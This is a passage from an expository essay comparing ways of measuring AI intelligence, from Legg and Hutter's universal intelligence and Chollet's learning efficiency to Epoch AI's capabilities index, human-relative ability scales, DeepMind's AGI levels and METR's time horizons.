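Anyone who still wants a single ranking has to choose how much weight to give each dimension. Legg and Hutter made an ambitious attempt at this. After comparing many earlier definitions, they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

An *agent* here is anything that acts, and an *environment* is whatever it acts in and gets rewards from. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent wins a dollar by correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head wins half the time. An intelligent agent would also notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

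Their measure adds up the agent's results across environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the *reference machine*.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit.
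- Σ (sigma) is an instruction to add up the results for every environment that a computer could model and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, its "universal intelligence".

Simple environments therefore count most. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 should predict 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Agents that tend to guess this way score higher under these weights.

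Suppose there are only two environments, a simple one with K = 2 and a complex one with K = 5. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32.

| | Result in the simple environment | Result in the complex environment | Legg and Hutter's score | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.153 | 0.7 |

Agent A's score is 0.9/4 + 0.1/32, or about 0.228, and agent B's is 0.5/4 + 0.9/32, or about 0.153. A therefore ranks higher under Legg and Hutter's weights, while B ranks higher under equal weights, even though the agents themselves are unchanged. A leads by 0.4 in the simple environment and B leads by 0.8 in the complex one, so A scores higher overall whenever the simple environment has more than twice the weight of the complex one. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, it has eight times the weight.

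A measure of general intelligence has to favour some environments over others. Equal weights aren't possible in general, because there are infinitely many environments and giving each the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a related obstacle, the "no free lunch" theorems. According to these theorems, all algorithms have the same average performance across all possible optimisation problems. An agent can therefore be better than average only on some of them, such as problems with regular patterns that it can learn.

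Favouring simple environments when scoring an agent's intelligence has odd results. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score. A computer uses about 100 bits to store twelve letters. A hospital or a battlefield would presumably take far more to describe, so an agent's performance there would hardly affect its score.

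Legg and Hutter argue that an agent with a very high score would also have to do reasonably well in many complex environments. That is plausible, because such an agent would have to be a very good learner. But Occam's razor still looks like a weak basis for the weights, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to it. Trying simple explanations first is sensible, but that doesn't mean we should care most about what a machine can do in simple worlds.

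There is also no general method for computing K, because a shorter program may still be running and there is no sure way to tell whether it will eventually produce the right description. Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback of their measure, but reply that they meant it as a definition, not a practical test. Mathematicians can't check a sequence of digits for every possible pattern either, but they have a clear definition of randomness and many useful tests for it.

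I find that reply fairly convincing for K, but it doesn't resolve the choice of reference machine, which affects even the ideal score. A reference machine works roughly like a programming language, which can make some things short to describe and others long. Switching to another machine changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits. This hardly matters for long descriptions, but ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by about a thousand. If a different machine swapped the two K values in the example, agent B would win by 0.241 to 0.053.

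*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that, with a suitable reference machine, any single environment can determine almost the whole score. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which Hutter wrote with Jan Leike, explores the problems this causes when there is no natural choice of machine. Legg and Hutter had suggested a criterion such as picking the machine with the fewest internal states. That would stop people from choosing a machine to favour a particular agent, but they would still have to explain why that machine is the right one.

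Legg and Hutter's measure rewards generality. Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess, and a crude program that mostly repeats whatever earned the most reward before would score higher. This is a reasonable way to rank general ability, but it could be badly misleading as a guide to effects, since a program that could only break into power stations would also score close to zero. Legg and Hutter didn't know where people would rank on their scale. They wondered whether people would do all that well compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses.

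### Chollet's alternative

AI100's four dimensions describe what a machine does but not how it acquired the skill, which is what matters to Chollet (2019) in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using an ability that would have let them learn many other things too. A programmer can instead write the skill into a machine or produce it with a huge amount of training data, in which case the machine's skill is better evidence of its builders' intelligence than of its own.

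Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. His measure accounts for the range of tasks, what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how hard it was to get from that experience to the new tasks. Suppose two programs reach the same strength at Go, one after ten million practice games and the other after a thousand. AI100's dimensions might not distinguish them. Chollet would call the second program far more intelligent, provided its programmers had not built in more knowledge of Go.

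Intelligence still comes in degrees on this view, but a calculator no longer counts as having any, because it never acquires a new skill, however fast it does arithmetic.

Chollet and AI100 also disagree about the "AI effect", the habit of no longer calling a technology AI once people are used to it. AI100 describes this as an ironic fate for the field. Chollet thinks the critics who do this have a point, because a chess program is the product of intelligent people and needn't be intelligent itself. He credits Hernández-Orallo's 2017 survey with identifying the underlying paradox, which is that researchers had been very successful at building systems that did tasks associated with intelligence, but the systems were not themselves intelligent.

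Chollet wants to measure how efficiently a system learns tasks that are relevant to humans. His ARC puzzles rely on basic ideas, such as the existence of objects and simple geometry, that he considers close to people's innate knowledge. This is meant to give people and machines a similar starting point. The no free lunch theorems lend some support to limiting the test to human tasks. No system can learn every possible task efficiently, so a test has to cover a limited range, and people most want machines to do human tasks.

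Testing machines only on human tasks is a sound way to compare them with people, but a poor way to decide what counts as intelligence. A machine might quickly learn skills that no person could, such as spotting relationships among thousands of measurements at once, and such a test could miss them. Legg and Hutter's measure would include those skills in principle, though nobody could calculate the result.

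The effects of AI often don't depend on how efficiently a machine learned its skill. If a program empties a bank's accounts, the bank loses just as much whether the program needed a hundred training examples or a billion. Chollet accepts that performance is the right measure when the only goal is to do the specified task. Learning efficiency matters more when conditions change, for instance when a household robot enters a kitchen unlike any its designers planned for.

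Efficiency is also hard to test. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the original ARC puzzles in late 2024, compared with 53.5% for the winner of that year's competition. But the competition limited computing power, and Pfister and Jud cite an estimate that o3's attempt cost $346,000, or roughly $3,500 a puzzle. They argue that a program can solve ARC puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of a few known operations, because it can check each combination against the examples before it answers. Most problems outside mathematics, such as choosing an operation for a patient, don't allow this kind of trial and error.

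If o3 did work this way, its score came partly from computing power, although Pfister and Jud were inferring its method from outside OpenAI. Under their own definition, an agent is more intelligent the more efficiently it achieves more diverse goals, in more diverse worlds, with less knowledge. They leave open how to weigh these criteria against each other, so a quick learner with a narrow range and a slow learner with a wide one remain unranked, like the calculator and the thermostat.

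### Kelly's argument that superhuman AI is a myth

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) drew a bolder conclusion from the many dimensions of intelligence. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, he argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept and superhuman AI a kind of myth. He pointed out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and that a squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns. He agreed that machines already exceed people in some ways and would do so in many more, but he thought no single machine would outdo us at everything we do.

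The conclusion doesn't follow just from intelligence having many dimensions. A partial order leaves many pairs unranked but still ranks some. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly, gives the example of a centre fielder in baseball, who needs the different skills of running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at all three. A machine that beat people on every dimension of intelligence would likewise be more intelligent than people.

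A reader commented under the post that we know which skills a centre fielder needs but may not understand intelligence as well. This is a fair objection to the claim that a machine leads on *every* dimension, since some dimensions may be unknown. But, as with capability thresholds, whether an AI can have a particular effect depends only on the abilities that effect requires. For example, a poor memory for acorns would not make a military AI less dangerous to an opposing army.

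Kelly's other argument was that engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist would. That may well be true of machines built with the same resources, but it doesn't mean that a general machine has to do worse than people. A family car, for example, is slower than a racing car and carries less than a lorry, but it is faster than any person and can carry more.

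Kelly could answer that cars can't climb stairs, and he did note that after 200 years of industry no single machine can beat an average person at everything. This is a good warning about physical machines, but abilities are easier to combine in software. A language model can pass arithmetic to a calculator and chess to a chess program, so it doesn't need to be the best at either.

The Princeton post predicted, much as Grace had, that if machine intelligence remained multi-dimensional, machines would pass people in one ability after another. Kelly's examples support that prediction much better than they support the idea that superhuman AI is a myth.

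### Whether narrow success leads to general intelligence

Machines might keep improving on one dimension after another and still never become generally intelligent. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, thought researchers too readily took success on a limited problem for the first step on a continuous path to human-like intelligence. He called this mistake the *first-step fallacy*. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he repeated his brother Stuart's joke that one might as well say the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Dreyfus thought machines lacked common sense, which lets people tell what is relevant in an unfamiliar situation. He believed people have it because they have bodies and live among other people, and he doubted that programmers could supply it by writing more rules.

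Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, took up his argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), where she listed as a fallacy the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. She also wrote the second AI100 report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), with sixteen others. Her view is compatible with the first panel's, although the two sound opposed, because narrow and general intelligence can be compared on the same dimensions even if progress on one doesn't lead to the other.

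The objection is right about many of AI's famous successes. Improving Deep Blue's chess would never have enabled it to drive. The White House expressed similar doubts when it described a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI. But narrow systems can have large effects even if they bring us no closer to general AI.

Language models are a partial answer to the objection. Much of their training consists of predicting the next piece of a text, which looks like a narrow task, but the trained model can translate, write software and argue about policy. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), leading systems in 2025 achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, did better than PhD-level experts on science tests, and completed some programming jobs that would take a person several hours. So learning one apparently narrow task can produce a wide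 range of abilities, and a good deal of AI now falls in the gap between narrow and general AI, which the White House described as a chasm.

The same report calls these systems' performance "jagged" because they still fail at some tasks that seem simple. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) gives the example of AI that could win gold at the mathematics olympiad but read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time.

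A sceptic could add, following Chollet, that developers achieved this breadth by training models on an enormous amount of human writing. A system with a thousand skills isn't necessarily good at acquiring another one. The rapid gains on ARC-AGI-2 are some evidence that newer models can handle problems they haven't seen before, but this evidence is limited because all the puzzles share a format that developers can prepare for. A model that solves them might still fail in a situation that nobody has written about.

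Language models came from deep learning, a different line of research, rather than from improvements to Deep Blue. Dreyfus may therefore have been right that the hand-written rules of his day would not lead to general intelligence, but he was too pessimistic about narrow tasks in general when he joked about the monkey. Nobody yet knows whether more training of the present kind will give language models what they still lack, or whether that will take another change of method as large as the one from rules to learning.

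## Measuring AI with one number or with many

If you know someone's height, you can guess their arm length and shoe size fairly well, because taller people tend to have longer arms and bigger feet. Similarly, if AI models that are better at one kind of task also tend to be better at others, one number could describe a model quite well, even though intelligence has many dimensions. Researchers can check this because companies now test each new model on dozens of *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of scored tasks.

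### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark is often useful for only a few years, or even months, because weak models all score close to zero on it and strong ones all score close to 100%. To follow progress for longer, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on one scale. They adapted a method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who took different tests. Roughly, a model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. Because each estimate depends on the other, a computer can search for the values that best fit all the scores at once.

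Epoch AI, where Ho works, uses an updated version of this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's *capability*, its value on the index.
- D is the benchmark's *difficulty*, on the same scale.
- α (alpha) is the benchmark's *slope*, or how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.

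A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a programming test, with the ARC-AGI puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope, so a small gain in capability changes the expected score more on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML.

To fix the scale, Epoch AI gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. By its figures, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Putting those values into the formula shows what the rise would mean on the two tests:

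| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 125.8 (GPT-4) | 17% | 2% |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 (GPT-5) | 59% | 72% |
| 167 (GPT-6 Astra) | 85% | 99% |

These are the formula's predictions, not the models' actual results. ARC-AGI separates models well between about 140 and 150, but it could hardly distinguish Astra from a stronger model, while WeirdML still could.

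Values on the index are meaningful only in comparison with each other. Epoch AI intends a gain of ten points to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but the scale's zero point is arbitrary, so Astra's score of 167 and GPT-4's 125.8 don't mean that Astra is a third more capable. The values also shift slightly whenever Epoch AI adds new results.

### How much one number captures

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe what a model can do. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and compared its predictions with the actual scores. On average, the formula accounted for 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40.

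That is a good fit for such a simple formula, but the errors are larger than the unexplained 29% suggests. That figure is a share of squared variation, so the typical error is still about half as large as the typical spread of scores (√0.29 ≈ 0.54). Some errors also follow a pattern. On a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a test that uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher.

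Epoch AI has also analysed the scores without assuming a single scale. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then another that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first sum captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it works much like an average across science, mathematics and programming.

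The next sum, which was only borderline significant, was high for models that were good at using computers and doing office tasks but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The remaining sums looked like noise.

Tests on people give a similar result. According to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models*, a general factor accounts for 40–50% of the variation in people's scores on mental tests. This similarity doesn't show that AI has a general intelligence much like ours, because the AI figure comes from models released at different times. If a psychologist tested six-year-olds and adults together, their vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed would be correlated, mostly because the adults were older. Epoch AI similarly warns that models released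 years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. It also had to fill in missing scores for its analysis using those of similar models, which may have made the common factor look stronger.

The abilities do seem to be related, though. When Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models, the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in programming therefore helps predict its rank in mathematics, but across categories one ranking typically accounts for only about 46% (0.68 squared) of the variation in the other.

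Other researchers have counted the factors differently. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. An analysis can't discover an ability that none of its tests require. Psychologists took decades to assemble tests that covered most relevant aspects of human intelligence, and AI may need different tests.

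### Why models improve at many things together

Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the common factor, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve them all at about the same time because customers want all of them.

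The difference matters for predicting dangerous abilities. In a deep world, a company that made its model better at mathematics would also make it better at breaking into computers, intentionally or not, and a government could get some warning from a general index. In a contingent world, the company could largely avoid a dangerous ability by not working on it, and the index would be a poor warning.

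Epoch AI took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Later figures are harder to interpret. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for particular fields, including mathematics, software and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model scoring 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model scoring 160 overall. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) used these indices and found that the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their overall scores, whereas earlier Claude models had larger gaps. Anthropic may have put more work into mathematics, or skill at programming may have carried over, but the scores can't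 distinguish between these explanations.

One possible test is to give models a task unlike anything in their training data and see whether the general index predicts the results. But outsiders don't know what the training data contains, so they can't be sure which tasks qualify.

Even if the common factor is deep, a general index is a risky substitute for testing a particular ability. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may score low on the index but be very capable in its own field. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same weakness.

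### Eighteen scales for tasks and people

Hernández-Orallo, who called intelligence a conglomerate of behavioural features, co-wrote *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026). The paper separates abilities into 18 dimensions, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, attention, understanding other minds and five kinds of knowledge. A language model rates how much each test question demands on each dimension, from 0 to 5 or more. A word problem about trains might demand a lot of quantitative reasoning but little knowledge of history.

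Two of the 18 dimensions describe the task more than any ability. *Atypicality* is how unusual the task is, and *volume* depends on how long a competent person would need to read and complete it. Both still help predict where a model will fail.

A level should also mean something comparable on every dimension. Romero and colleagues therefore tie levels to how rare success is among all the people in the world:

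L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population who would succeed, and B is the *base*, the factor by which success becomes rarer at each level. The original scales assumed a base of 10:

| Level | Share of people who would succeed (base 10) |
|---|---|
| 0 up to 1 | 10–100% |
| 1 up to 2 | 1–10% |
| 2 up to 3 | 0.1–1% |
| 3 up to 4 | 0.01–0.1% |

Take a question from PISA, an international test for 15-year-olds, which asks for a man's walking speed given the length of his steps. In the PISA sample, 19% answered correctly. If 19% of all people could answer it, its level in base 10 would be −log₁₀(0.19), or about 0.7, which is in the easiest band. (Romero and colleagues sometimes use an older formula that puts every task half a level higher.)

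When they compared the ratings with estimates of how many people would succeed, the base turned out to differ greatly between dimensions:

| Dimension | Estimated base | How much rarer success becomes two levels up |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | About 1,000 times |
| Attention | 17 | About 300 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | About 26 times |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | About 3 times |
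| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | About 2.6 times |

With the estimated base for quantitative and logical reasoning (1.74 before rounding), the walking question moves from level 0.7 to level 3, because 1/1.74³ is about 19%. The question and the people haven't changed. The estimates also imply that levels on the original scales aren't comparable across dimensions. A model that moved up two levels in attention would have overtaken far more people than one that moved up two levels in comprehension. After adjusting the scales, Romero and colleagues find that current AI does better relative to people in knowledge than in other dimensions.

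The method's weakest part is its estimate of p, since nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues gave language models the success rate in a known group and asked them to estimate the rate for the whole world, allowing for schooling, age, health and forgetting. To check this approach, they gave models the results of a smaller group of test-takers, such as the younger ones, and had them predict the results of everyone who took the test.

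This worked very well on one set of reasoning questions, with an average error of only 3–4 percentage points, but much less well on TIMSS, an international test of schoolchildren in mathematics and science. The models' predictions there had correlations of about 0.5–0.7 with the true results. Using each smaller group's own unadjusted success rates gave an average correlation of 0.83, so the adjustment seems to have made the ordering of questions worse. For one cluster of countries, including Singapore, Finland and Egypt, the correlation was close to zero.

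Some of the bases are also doubtful. Questions rated as harder in understanding other minds were slightly easier for people, probably because there were too few difficult examples. Much of the data comes from tests for schoolchildren, which presumably include few questions that only one adult in 10,000 could answer. The scales are probably most reliable in the range where ordinary people differ and least reliable at the top, the range needed to compare the strongest AI.

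### Levels of AGI and lists of abilities

Google DeepMind researchers have proposed something between one number and a full profile. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, who include Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, rate a system by how well it performs and how general it is:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator | People doing small tasks through an online marketplace |
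| 1: Emerging | At least equal to an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet |

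The examples date from September 2023, so "none yet" describes the systems of that time. Morris and colleagues put the calculator at level 0 because they don't count it as AI, whereas AI100 put it on the same spectrum as the brain.

A general system's level is the one it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, so it can be much better at some of them. Language models in 2023 were "competent" at short essays but only "emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish this mixture of levels, partly because the order in which a system gains abilities can affect safety. They would worry about a system that learned chemical engineering before ethical reasoning.

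The table is less exact than it looks. Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, and they offer no benchmark. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people can't do everything either. Two laboratories could therefore assign the same system different levels without either making a mistake.

Morris and colleagues also use a different comparison group from Romero and colleagues. Suppose one person in 1,000 reads a certain language, and an AI translates it better than half of those readers. Morris and colleagues would call the AI "competent" because they compare it only with people who know the language. Only one person in 2,000 could do as well or better, so the task would be above level 3 on a base-10 scale for the whole world. Both descriptions are correct. An employer looking for a translator would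 care more about the comparison with other translators, while a traveller who can't read the language might care more about the comparison with everyone.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of AGI that divides it into ten abilities. Looking at the separate scores makes gaps easier to see. If each ability counted for a tenth of the total, a system with full marks on nine and nothing on the tenth would score 90%, even though the missing ability could be a bottleneck. Without long-term memory, for example, the system might be excellent at answering questions, but a firm couldn't train it as it would train a new employee, because it would forget everything by the next day.

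### Two scores for the same model

A single figure can also mislead when it measures only one ability, because it depends on how the testers define success. METR's *time horizon*, for instance, measures AI by the length of the tasks it can do. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how often a model succeeds. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

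On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. Assuming the usual S-shaped curve, these two figures are enough to work out the rest:

| Time a skilled person would need | Predicted chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

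For 99% reliability, the curve would give a horizon of about seven seconds. That is far outside the range where the curve is trustworthy, but it shows how much the headline figure depends on the reliability required. The 50% figure may suit a programmer who can quickly test the result, but not a bank that can't check the work.

A model may finish a five-hour task in minutes, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works. The horizon also can't be applied to all human work, because the tasks come mostly from one field.

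The general index predicts the horizon quite well. Ho and colleagues found that it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks they could check. When Epoch AI launched its index, a five-point rise corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon. If that still held, the 41 points between GPT-4 and Astra would be about eight doublings, or a 300-fold increase. A steady rise on the index can therefore accompany exponential growth in the horizon.

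GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a score can depend on the software around a model. ARC-AGI-3 tests a model on small computer games without giving it the rules or the goal, which it has to work out by playing. People can solve all of the games. The model needs software called a *harness* to present the game, carry out its moves and manage its record of earlier play.

Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing that record. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports both scores, while OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites 99.9%. The lower score is fairer for comparing Astra with its competitors, but the higher one better indicates what people can do with it given suitable software. A regulator worried about misuse should arguably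 use the higher score, because criminals don't have to use a standard harness.

Rankings can also change with the choice of tests. Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index in September 2026, but on Artificial Analysis's index it tied for first with Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In *AI #195*, the blogger Zvi reported a similar difference for their successors, with GPT-6.2 Astra matching Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index but scoring three points lower on Artificial Analysis's. The indexes can disagree without either being wrong because they combine different tests.

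### People as the unit

Most of these measures compare AI with people. Romero and colleagues use the share of people who would succeed, Morris and colleagues use percentiles of skilled adults, and METR uses hours of human work. Epoch AI's index is an exception because its formula contains no human scores, but people chose its benchmarks, mostly picking tasks that matter to people.

The critics of the Turing test objected to rewarding a machine for behaving like a person, which these measures don't do. An AI can reach a long time horizon by methods no programmer would use, and it gains nothing by making mistakes on purpose. Romero and colleagues compare their approach to using the average human foot as a unit of length, which doesn't imply that a good table should be one foot long.

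This defence is mostly convincing, but the scale can't measure tasks that no person can do. In base 10, a task that only one of the world's roughly eight billion people could do would be just below level 10, and the scale can't rank anything harder. Similarly, nobody can time a person on a task that people can't finish. Morris and colleagues put all such abilities, such as communicating with animals, in a "superhuman" category that they don't divide further.

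A scale based on people also assumes that tasks become harder for machines in roughly the same order as for us. Romero and colleagues cite evidence that AI and people tend to make more errors on the same questions when the measure of difficulty is good. There are exceptions, such as AI that can win a mathematics olympiad but can't reliably read a clock. Sorting a million names by hand would take someone months, yet even a simple computer can do it in seconds. The time a task takes a person is therefore a poor measure of how much intelligence a machine needs to do it, though it is a good measure of how much work the machine saves.

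Romero and colleagues also point out that the whole population includes babies and people with dementia, so it may be easier for AI to match than a group of healthy, educated adults. Hernández-Orallo noted that technology keeps changing what people can do, which makes human performance what Genewein and colleagues call a moving target. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing superintelligence with large groups of experts who have only the technology of 2010.

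METR's measure could have the same problem. If new AI tools let programmers do a four-hour task in two hours, and METR timed them again with those tools, a model's horizon on such tasks would halve even though its abilities had not changed.
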